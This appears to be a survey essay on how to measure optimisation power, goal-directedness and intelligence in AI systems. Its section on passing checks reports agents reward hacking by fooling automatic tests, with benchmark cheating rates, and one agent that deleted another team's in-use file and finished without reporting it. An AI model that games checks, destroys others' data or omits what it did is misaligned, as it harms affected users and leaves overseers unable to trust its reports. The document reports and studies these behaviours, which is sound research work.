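The problem with this score is that it grows without limit as success approaches certainty. Raising the chance of success from 50 per cent to 99 scores 2.3 bits, and raising it to 99.9 scores 4.0. For certain success, the second term in the sum becomes ½ log₂(0.5 / 0), which is infinite, because failures that sometimes happen under the default now have zero probability. Real systems are never perfectly reliable, but their scores still depend heavily on failure rates too small to measure. A system that has succeeded in all of a thousand trials might fail once in a thousand attempts, which would score 4.0 bits, or once in a million, which would score 9.0.

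Swapping p and p′ in the formula would give certain success a score of 1 bit, the same as Yudkowsky's. The score would instead be infinite when a system achieves something that was impossible by default. Garrabrant's version can give such a system a finite score. If the system succeeds 90 per cent of the time, it scores 3.3 bits.

Without linearity, the score also no longer breaks down into contributions from each outcome. Certain success scores infinity and certain failure scores −1 bit, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them recreates the default, which scores 0. The sequel compares this to having entropy without a notion of information.

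Garrabrant's measure uses utilities, but it can still be a poor guide to how much better an outcome is. If nearly full use of the hand were worth 3.999, guaranteeing it would score 3.3 bits, while guaranteeing full use, worth 4, would score infinity. When a goal has only two outcomes, how much better one is than the other doesn't affect the score. This is true of any measure that meets the rescaling and shifting requirements, because those two changes can turn a trivial difference in utility into an enormous one. No such measure can be used to answer Stuart Armstrong's question about how much an AI system could change.

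### Whether a ranking is enough

Altair now thinks optimisation doesn't need utilities. In 2012 he thought ignoring them lost something, because two systems could achieve the same result and get the same score even though one had missed far better outcomes. His *draft introduction to optimization* (2023) uses only an ordering of states, which gives the direction of optimisation, and default probabilities, which give the amount. In the discussion below it, he accepts that this defines whether one state is better or worse than another, but not how bad a state is.

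He defended this view in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* by separating optimisation from agency. Gradient descent moves whichever way reduces the error, and natural selection produces random mutations, some of which die out. Neither has to weigh one gamble against another, but an agent does, because it knows its actions have uncertain results. Suppose five states run from A, the worst, to E, the best, and an agent in state C has two options. The first gives a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D. The second gives a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. If the states are equally spaced at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both options have an expected utility of 2.4, so the choice depends entirely on how the real spacing differs from that.

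Other readers thought the line was less clear. One pointed out that gradient descent is a local way of minimising a utility, and another said that an agent could pick an action without comparing the gambles, for instance by mixing them. Altair acknowledged he wasn't fully confident that processes like evolution can't be described as maximising expected utility.

Altair works with deterministic systems, where each starting point leads to a single path. The hand counterexample can't arise there, because a better outcome never scores fewer bits than a worse one. His *Draft: The optimization toolbox* then subtracts the average result over a range of starting points, so that a system gets credit only for beating its default behaviour. This is a reasonable way to describe a result that has already happened, but it is less useful for describing an ability, since a system that can usually do something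 will sometimes fail.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, from a 2024 AI safety research programme, develops this point by comparing two agents. The first has equal chances of reaching the best and third-best states, and the second reaches either the second-best or the fourth-best. If the second agent gets its better result 80 per cent of the time, the ordering can't determine which agent did better. An ordering can still settle some gambles. If the second agent gets its better result only half the time, the first is at least as likely to reach any given level or better, so it does better whatever the utilities are.

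The post finds that using bits to fill the gap turns the problem back into maximising a numerical reward. It also finds difficulties when nothing is random, because an ordering of states doesn't determine when to judge a system and provides no numbers to average over time. For example, one system might reach an excellent state and then slip back, while another improves slowly and keeps its gains. Dovetail, which bases its definition of optimisation on orderings, largely agrees about the limits. Its page on *Order-theoretic optimization* notes that an ordering shows whether a system is moving upwards, but that comparing the strength of two systems typically takes a probability measure or even a utility function. Dovetail's list of measures includes expected utility only for systems that contain an identifiable optimiser.

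So someone has to specify the utilities for any system that faces uncertain results, and Proposition 1 limits what a well-behaved score can add to those utilities.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) keeps the utilities and sets two conditions on k, its number for an agent's optimising power. Expected utility must never fall as k rises, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability must end up close to the best achievable value. One rule that meets both conditions multiplies each outcome's initial probability by e raised to the power of k times its utility, then rescales the results to sum to one. Another assigns all the probability to the best outcome for any k above zero. Depending on the rule, an agent with k = 1 could therefore do slightly better than the default or achieve the best possible outcome.

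Proposition 1 still applies here, because k only puts levels of power in order. Replacing k with k² everywhere would satisfy the same conditions, so it isn't meaningful to call an agent with k = 10 twice as powerful as one with k = 5. In one of its models, the paper also sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, which only fixes a zero and a unit for utility. Neither choice undermines the paper's own results, which concern what happens as k grows without limit and don't depend on how much power a given k represents.

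## Telling goal pursuit apart from accident and from skill

The scores described so far assume that the observer knows the system's goal. An observer who doesn't know it has to infer it from behaviour, but any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a heater that runs on a timer from seven to eight every morning perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which it runs at exactly those hours and 0 to every other history. A stone lying in a field maximises a similar function. If maximising some utility function were enough to count as pursuing a goal, everything would pursue goals, and the claim that future AI systems will do so would give no reason to worry.

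The heater's utility function only restates the heater's behaviour. Nobody could write it down without already knowing when the heater runs, so it predicts nothing new. For a thermostat, however, a utility function that depends only on room temperature, and is highest at 20 degrees, predicts that the heating will come on when someone opens a window in January, even if nobody has seen that happen.

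*Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions two ways of using this difference. One is to penalise complicated utility functions. The paper adopts the other, which is to consider only utility functions over things other than the system's own actions, such as the temperature of the room. This rules out the function made to fit the timer.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. In the paper's example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then goes left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

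The calculation starts by predicting what a mouse that wants cheese would do. A clumsy mouse can want cheese and still miss it, so the calculation covers every attainable success rate, from never to always, and finds the most random policy that achieves each one. For a rate of 80 per cent, that policy goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 whether the cheese is on the left or the right. Other policies have the same overall rate, such as one that always succeeds when the cheese is on the left and succeeds 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right. Predicting this uneven policy would mean assuming, without reason, that the mouse does better on one side.

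The next step is to find the policy in this family that best predicts the real mouse. Its accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever the mouse did. If the predicted chance of going to the cheese is q, the accuracy is

0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q)

This is highest when q is 0.8, where it is −0.50. The last step subtracts the accuracy of a uniform guess, which here is a coin toss with an accuracy of ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a mouse that never misses, the best prediction is q = 1, which is always right and has an accuracy of 0, so that mouse's goal-directedness is 0.69 nats.

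A mouse that always turns left scores zero. Its behaviour is completely regular, but it finds the cheese only half the time, so assuming that it wants cheese predicts its turns no better than a coin toss. If the measure allowed utility functions over the mouse's own turns, a preference for turning left would predict its behaviour perfectly, and the mouse would also score 0.69.

In this example, each policy in the family chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β is the "rationality parameter". At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. The 80 per cent mouse has β = ln 2, which gives the two directions weights of 2 and ½, or odds of four to one. In problems with many steps, the value of an action also depends on the partly random choices that follow it. The algorithm raises β while the real system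 gets more utility than the predicted one, and lowers β when the real system gets less.

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what the goal is. For instance, a company might suspect that its recommendation software influences users' preferences but not know in which direction. The measure is then the highest score across a whole class of utility functions. For the mouse, only three need testing, because the zero and scale of utility make no difference. The mouse may prefer getting the cheese, prefer missing it, or not care.

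### Defeating a goal, and larger problems

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because never getting the cheese is one of the attainable levels of success, and the most random policy at that level predicts this mouse perfectly. Yudkowsky's measure would give it zero bits. The two measures differ because maximum entropy goal-directedness measures how hard the behaviour is to explain as an accident. A mouse with no interest in cheese would get it about half the time, so always missing it is as hard to explain as always getting it. For anyone who dislikes this result, the paper suggests making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random. This change is necessary if the score is meant to show how well a system serves a goal.

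The highest possible score also grows with the size of the problem, because it is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. One choice between left and right allows at most 0.69 nats, and ten allow 6.9. This is reasonable if the score measures evidence, since a longer series of choices makes it easier to rule out luck. But it makes scores from different tasks hard to compare. Four trials with the 80 per cent mouse total 0.77 nats, more than the perfect mouse can get in one trial. Dividing by the maximum would give the 80 per cent mouse 0.28 regardless of the number of trials, but the result would no longer show how much evidence there was.

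The paper's experiments use CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes pushes it a square too far upwards. In one experiment, the agents mixed good moves with random ones, and their scores fell towards zero as the proportion of random moves rose from 10 to 90 per cent. This happened both when the calculation used the true reward and when it included a search for a utility function.

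The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to up to four. Each policy was the best possible for its version of the task, but the score for the true reward fell as the goal grew, because more policies would have done well. The score stayed high when the calculation searched for a utility function instead of using the true reward. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares alone. An observer who didn't know the reward would have concluded, from good evidence, that the agent had a narrower goal than the real one.

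A theorem in the paper shows that a similar problem arises with goals about different times. If a system's choices affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, the system must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as it does for any goal about next week. An observer therefore doesn't need to wait a week for evidence, but a high score can't show whether tomorrow's state is the system's final goal or only a step towards something else.

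The paper acknowledges several limits to the measure. Calculating it requires running different policies in the system's environment, which may be impractical in large environments. The score also depends heavily on which variables are measured. A system could be pursuing something that nobody recorded, which would make its score misleadingly low, so a low score isn't evidence that the system has no goals. The score also covers only the situations that the system meets, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment. The paper suggests that looking inside a network for its goals might eventually work better, but that behavioural tests are more practical for now.

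### How much of its ability a system uses

The score doesn't separate how much a mouse wants the cheese from how good it is at finding it. One mouse might try as hard as it can but go to the cheese only 80 per cent of the time because its sense of smell is poor. Another might have an excellent nose but wander off one time in five. Both score 0.19 nats.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tries to separate the two by comparing a model's result with the best it could have managed. Its formula is

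share of ability used = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

The paper calls this share "goal-directedness", a narrower meaning than predictability. The mouse with the poor nose scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1, because it can do no better than 80 per cent. The distracted mouse scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A score above 1 would mean the tester had underestimated the system's ability.

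It is hard to know what a language model could do at full ability, so the researchers chose tasks that divide into parts. They tested each model on the parts separately and used the results to predict how well it would do on the whole task. The tasks involved three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In the simplest, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of about 10 per cent, so a good estimate needed several readings.

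In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors, added errors of the same size to the true heights of all the blocks, and worked out which two blocks a model with that measuring ability would pick. They repeated this 10,000 times to get the tower height expected if the model used its full ability. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and a model's measuring ability would allow 17. If its actual towers average 16, it has used half its ability.

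Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible, which takes some thought but no measuring. In a third, the model also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not use their full ability, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the height for a larger task than when estimating the height was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then used the single measurements anyway. It built worse towers than it could have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini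 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability.

The models ranked quite differently by this share than by skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models on the task that combined planning with building, so they had used less of their ability. Their order by this share was roughly the same across the four tasks, and similar in a test of how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the share is a fairly stable property of a model, at least in tasks with blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though they stayed well below its estimated ability, and suggesting that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

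The method depends on models trying harder at small tasks than at large ones. If a model is also careless when measuring a single block, the researchers will underestimate its ability and the share will come out too high. A low share is ambiguous too, because the test covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A developer may have trained the model to finish promptly or keep its answers short, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing those goals effectively.

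Goal-directedness and capability are therefore separate quantities, and the phrase "better at pursuing goals" mixes them. Suppose two models each build a 16-centimetre tower, but the first could have reached 17 centimetres and the second could not have built any higher. A better prompt or a little more training might improve the first model quickly, while the second would need a new ability. Someone forecasting what AI systems will do next year would want to know which of these cases applies.

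The models in that evaluation are now old. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same concern, that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability and not because it lacks the goal. It tests an agent's basic abilities first and then alters the environment. Changes that left the difficulty the same made little difference to the agent's behaviour, but irrelevant features that looked like goals did affect it. An agent that can be distracted in this way pursues its goal less reliably than its performance in ordinary environments suggests.

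### Consistent aims and scattered errors

A system that misses its goal may be pursuing a different one, or it may be pursuing nothing in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to measure which is happening by asking a model the same question many times. They divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The model's "error-incoherence" is the proportion of its error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its answers vary but are right on average.

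One version of the incoherence measure uses squared errors. Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and a model answers B every time. Its bias² is 2 and its variance is 0, so its incoherence is 0. Another model answers A 40 per cent of the time and B, C and D 20 per cent each. Its bias² is 0.48 and its variance is 0.72, so its incoherence is 0.6.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Difficulty could explain some of this, because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were still much more incoherent,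 although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

The effect of model size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers and using a larger reasoning budget both reduced incoherence. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of more capable systems on harder tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

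This is useful evidence against assuming that a capable system must be consistent. But a system whose answers vary can still have an aim. Suppose a model gives the right answer nine times out of ten and gives the same wrong answer, B, whenever it errs. In the squared-error version, its bias² is 0.02 and its variance is 0.18, so its incoherence is 0.9. If its mistakes were scattered evenly over B, C and D, its incoherence would be 0.93. The two scores are nearly the same, although only the first pattern of mistakes favors a particular wrong answer. This doesn't undermine the finding about long reasoning, since accuracy was similar in both halves. But a system that pursues a wrong goal only now and then, when an opportunity comes up, would look incoherent.

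### Passing the check without doing the task

Cheating by AI agents is often an occasional deviation of this kind, and it can leave the task score looking excellent. Many tasks have an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. An agent can pass the check by doing the work or by finding a way to fool it. An agent whose goal is to do the task would behave the same as one whose goal is to pass the check until a shortcut appears.

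Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents take such shortcuts. For each of 20 models, it gives the proportion of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the highest rates, which were 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

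*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Anyone who checked only the free space would have recorded a success. If pass rate were the only evidence, a model that cheated in most of its runs could look better at pursuing the stated goal than an honest one that sometimes failed.

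The ranking of the most honest models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 4.1 per cent, but Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. That interval is still much narrower than the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent. Even the lowest rate matters for an agent that works all day, because an agent that cheats independently in 0.8 per cent of runs has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred runs. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn the habit in training, which rewards passing a check even if the task is not done. In such cases, training may have worked very well at raising the score it was given.

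A cheating rate depends on both the model and the opportunities to cheat that the tester gives it. CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, produces much higher rates than Gray Swan's. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest rate on CheatBench, at 11 per cent, and that the next best model cheats 39 per cent of the time. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents chances to skip verification steps or tamper with the code that evaluates them, and its rates for 13 somewhat older models range from 0 to only 13.9 per cent.

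Differences this large make it unwise to treat any of the rates as a fixed trait. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction as simple as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep the cheating under control. *CheatBench* (2026) warns that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that the testers had planned. An agent that scores zero may still cheat when it finds a shortcut the testers didn't anticipate.

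## Averaging over many goals and environments

A measure of how well a system pursues goals has to combine scores from several goals, usually as a weighted average. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, agent A might score 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in a second, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.7. If the first environment has two thirds of the weight, A averages 0.67 and B averages 0.57. If the second has two thirds, B leads by 0.63 to 0.43. B also leads with equal weights, by 0.60 to 0.55, and A leads only when the first environment has more than five ninths of the weight.

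When the range of environments is wide enough, no agent does at least as well in all of them as an agent that behaves differently, so any ranking of the two depends on the weights. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for the class of all environments that a computer could simulate. If two agents would ever act differently in the same situation, some environment in the class leads both of them there, then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts as the first would and nothing to any other. Another environment does the same for an agent that acts as the second would.

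### Universal intelligence

The best-known weighting comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the universal intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every computable environment μ.

V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. The best guess is one if the coins are fair, but a good agent would notice a bias and change its guess. The formula includes only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1, which keeps V finite without a separate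 rule for discounting future rewards.

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has a short program, because a simple loop can print it, but a typical random string of that length has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Agent A's first environment would have twice the weight of the second if its shortest program were one bit shorter.

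An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not on how hard it is to do well there. An elaborate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is very easy, but it has little weight. Specialists such as Deep Blue score low because chess is only one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions led to reward after each observation, and usually repeats them, would score higher than Deep Blue.

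Nobody can compute the score exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires knowing what all the shorter programs do, and no general method can identify all the ones that never finish. The agent with the highest possible score, Hutter's theoretical AIXI, is uncomputable for the same reason. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more initial probability, updates on what it observes, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

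### Estimating the score by sampling

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the score by testing agents in environments produced by randomly generated programs. If coin tosses determine a program's bits, each extra bit halves the chance of getting that program. Shorter programs therefore come up more often, and a plain average over the sample gives the environments roughly the right weights. The result differs slightly from the original formula because it counts every program that produces an environment, not just the shortest.

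They wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces a random symbol. Each program read the agent's actions and output a reward and an observation. A slow program might never finish, so they discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps in a single round. They also ran each program a second time with the signs of the rewards flipped, which gave an agent acting at random an average reward of zero.

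The researchers tested most of the agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected. Random behaviour scored lowest, followed by several standard learning algorithms, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, scored highest. MC-AIXI learned slowly and did relatively worse in shorter trials, so the ranking depended on how long the agents had to learn.

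These results suggest that the score is a sensible measure of general learning ability, at least for simple agents. But the environments had little in common with most of the goals people care about. Nearly 40 per cent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found the very shortest programs uninteresting and many of those with about 30 symbols incomprehensible.

### The case for favouring simple environments

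If every environment is given the same weight instead, the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every search method does equally well on average. The same thing happens in a small guessing game. An agent guesses three binary digits in turn and sees each one after guessing it. The eight possible sequences have equal weight. Whatever the agent has seen so far, half of the sequences that fit continue with 0 and half with 1, so every guessing rule averages 1.5 correct digits out of 3.

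Unequal weights break the tie. Suppose 000 and 111 each get a quarter of the weight and the other six sequences share the rest equally. If the first guess is always 0, repeating the previous digit after that now averages 1.83 correct guesses, while switching to the opposite digit each time averages 1.17.

Some critics argue that the theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems assume equal weights, which their measure doesn't use. It couldn't use them, because equal weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. This is a good answer to the critics, but it doesn't show that simple environments should get more weight. If most of the weight went to sequences that keep changing, the second of the two guessing rules would count as more intelligent.

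Legg and Hutter's positive argument relies on Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 for the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward people for using Occam's razor. The weights in universal intelligence reward machines for using it too.

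They also use the principle to separate intelligence from luck. In another example, a stranger offers someone twenty ten-dollar notes, one at a time. Saying yes wins each note, until the thirteenth yes gets the person shot. Someone who doesn't notice the pattern might say no at the right moment and survive, but saying yes was still the intelligent choice. Averaging over many environments, with more weight on those where simple patterns continue, gives a higher score to someone who follows the pattern.

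More recently, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) defended the simplicity weighting in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter. They argue that the weighting follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory, and that restricting the measure to a narrower set of environments would add strong assumptions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

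The objection seems right for most practical purposes. Occam's razor helps an agent decide what to believe, but a tester has to decide which results matter. A hospital that wants a system to schedule its operations should care how well the system handles hospitals, even if describing a hospital takes a long program. The simplicity weighting is easier to defend when the tester has no idea which environments the agent will face.

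The choice could affect whether machines count as better than people. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that human brains are quite specialised for information from human senses, and that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Legg and Veness mention an experiment in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm in small, randomly structured environments.

### How far the reference machine matters

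The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Veness point out that a reference machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that lists can describe compactly. One with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in would give more weight to physical tasks. The choice of machine therefore partly determines which goals count most.

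The usual reply is that the choice of reference machine changes K by no more than a constant. Any reference machine can run another's programs through a translator program, so the shortest description grows by at most the translator's length. This hardly matters when the description is millions of bits long. But the weights are exponential in K, so a ten-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. Making the first environment's program two bits longer relative to the second's would be enough to reverse the order of agents A and B.

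Leike and Hutter show that the problem can be arbitrarily severe. In one construction, they take an ordinary set of weights, multiply each by 0.001, and give the remaining 0.999 to a single environment, where one first move leads to full reward forever and the other leads to none. Every environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate version of the measure. Yet every agent that makes the good move scores above 0.999 and every agent that makes the bad one scores below 0.001, however well it does in other environments.

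The same method can give AIXI a score close to zero while other agents score close to 1, just by making AIXI's first move the bad one. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the highest possible. If only a fixed number of rounds count, some machine gives every policy the same score.

AIXI can also go wrong if its initial beliefs come from a badly chosen universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter describe a version that starts out convinced that leaving a fixed routine will end all reward forever. It follows the routine as long as it expects even a little reward from doing so, so it never learns that the belief is false. Under ordinary weights, this agent can score close to the minimum.

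These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find one based on how easily machines can simulate each other, but the probability distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine leaves open which standard to choose. It may not exclude much either. A bad machine that makes AIXI keep to its routine whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs only about ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine.

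The experiments with BF are more encouraging. Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols, the order of the outputs and the time limit for each round, and got similar results. But these were small changes to one machine, and they accept that other machines need testing. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly capable agents. Until someone shows this, a universal intelligence score means little unless it is reported with the reference machine used.

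### Given goals and a system's own goal

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment supplies the reward, so each environment also contains a goal. Universal intelligence therefore measures how well a system achieves the goals it is given, rather than how well it pursues a goal of its own. Legg and Hutter say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to judge the state of the world, and that they put the goal system in the environment for simplicity.

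*measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, a forum post, illustrates the problem using the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. A test that rewards making staples would give this machine a low score, but it would be silly to conclude that the machine is stupid. A high score doesn't reveal a system's own goal either, since the system may collect reward only as a step towards something else.

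The post suggests measuring how well a system achieves things that are useful for almost any goal, such as getting energy. The paperclip maker and a staple maker would then score about the same. This avoids choosing a final goal, but it still favours some goals over others. The post acknowledges that someone who wanted to die as soon as possible would score badly, however skilfully they pursued that goal. Someone too impatient to gather resources first would also score badly.

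Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed a measure that looks for a goal in the system's behaviour. A policy has "goal-directed intelligence" of at least g if there are a utility function and a set of beliefs about the environment for which every policy that does at least as well satisfies

cost of the policy ≥ cost of the beliefs + cost of the utility function + g

All three terms are measured in bits. The term for the beliefs is their KL divergence from a default that favours simple environments, and the other two are description lengths. A high value of g means the goal is much easier to describe than any behaviour that serves it equally well. The heater on a timer scores roughly zero for the utility function that rewards it for running from seven to eight, because describing that function takes about as many bits as describing the timer.

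Description length alone would make some difficult achievements look simple. A short program that tries every line of play could play perfect chess if it had unlimited time. One version of Kosoy's measure therefore adds terms for memory and for the logarithm of running time. Searching through 2ⁿ possibilities then adds about n bits, roughly the same as storing an n-bit answer. The measure can also count computation done in advance, which for a neural network would be training. If a game's rules and goal have a complexity of 1,000 bits, and every policy that plays as well as a certain champion has a complexity of at least 1,300, the champion scores at least 300.

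This is closely related to Yudkowsky's bits of optimisation, with the policy itself as the outcome and a default probability that halves with each extra bit of description length. If the shortest policy that plays as well as the champion takes 1,300 bits to describe, the default chance of playing that well is roughly one in 2¹³⁰⁰, which scores about 1,300 bits. Kosoy's measure then subtracts the 1,000 bits for the goal and beliefs. This kind of default also answers one objection to Yudkowsky's measure, because ten million identical binary digits score very few bits if short programs are more likely than long ones.

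Changing the reference machine shifts Kosoy's measure by at most a constant, which is an advantage over universal intelligence. However, a system that can only play chess could score very high, because skill at one goal is enough. The measure is better suited to showing that a system pursues some goal skilfully than to comparing systems across many goals. It is also unclear how to calculate it for a large network, and Kosoy lists the difficulty of computing it as an open problem.

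### What equal scores can hide

*From AGI to ASI* uses universal intelligence as a conceptual scale and doesn't calculate any scores. Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is partway along the scale, artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much further along, and AIXI is at the end. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the measure literally. They need only a large difference between AGI and ASI, so they don't set an exact threshold for either.

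The report says that a trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. AIXI is a learning procedure, so its counterpart is a network's architecture together with its training algorithm. A trained model has already learned from an enormous amount of data, and comparing it with an AIXI that hasn't seen that data mixes up how well a system learns with how much it has already learned.

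Genewein and colleagues also note that two agents with similar scores below the maximum can have very different abilities, for instance because they specialise in different tasks. Agents A and B both average 0.59 if the first environment has five ninths of the weight, but A is much better than B in the first environment and does poorly in the second. Someone who used only the average to choose an agent for the second environment would have no reason to prefer B. Scales that combine many benchmark results into one number can hide similar differences.

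### Combining a person's possible goals

Another way to choose an average is to state what should score higher and derive the formula from that. Heitzig and Potham (2026) do this for people's goals in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which describes an AI system that would protect people's power to get what they want without having to know what that is. For each goal a person might have, the system estimates the person's chance of attaining it, discounted for delay. It must then combine these numbers, which run from 0 to 1, into one score for the person's power.

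Four of their axioms make the score depend on a sum with one term for each goal:

- It doesn't matter which goals are attainable, only how many and how reliably.
- The score changes smoothly, and being better able to attain any goal raises it.
- Goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which situation gives more power.
- Adding a goal that the person can't attain changes nothing.

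A fifth axiom favours reliability. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase the person's power. The sixth says that discounting every capability by the same factor must not change which situation ranks higher, and this forces each term in the sum to be a power of the capability. The last axiom says that if someone's goals divide into two independent areas of life, the scores for the two areas must add up to the score for both, which requires a logarithm. With bits as the unit, the formula is

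power = log₂ Σ Cᶻ

where C is the person's capability for each goal and z is some number greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.

The preference for reliability is a value judgement, and it can change who counts as more powerful. Suppose one person is certain to attain whichever of two goals they choose, while another has a 50% chance of attaining whichever of four they choose. With z = 2, the first person has 1 bit of power and the second has 0. With z = 1, both have 1 bit, and with z = ½, the second person has more, at 1.5 bits. Heitzig and Potham's axiom rules out z = 1 and z = ½, but someone who cared more about keeping many possibilities open might reject the axiom. Universal intelligence treats reward in the same way as z = 1, since earning half the reward in twice as many equally weighted environments gives the same total.

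Treating all goals alike is also a value judgement, because it gives finding a good restaurant the same importance as recovering from an illness. The result then depends on how someone divides up the goals. A person who can always get either tea or coffee, whichever they choose, has 0 bits of power if "a hot drink" is the only goal on the list, but 1 bit if the list has tea and coffee as separate goals.

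## Comparing a system with people on equal terms

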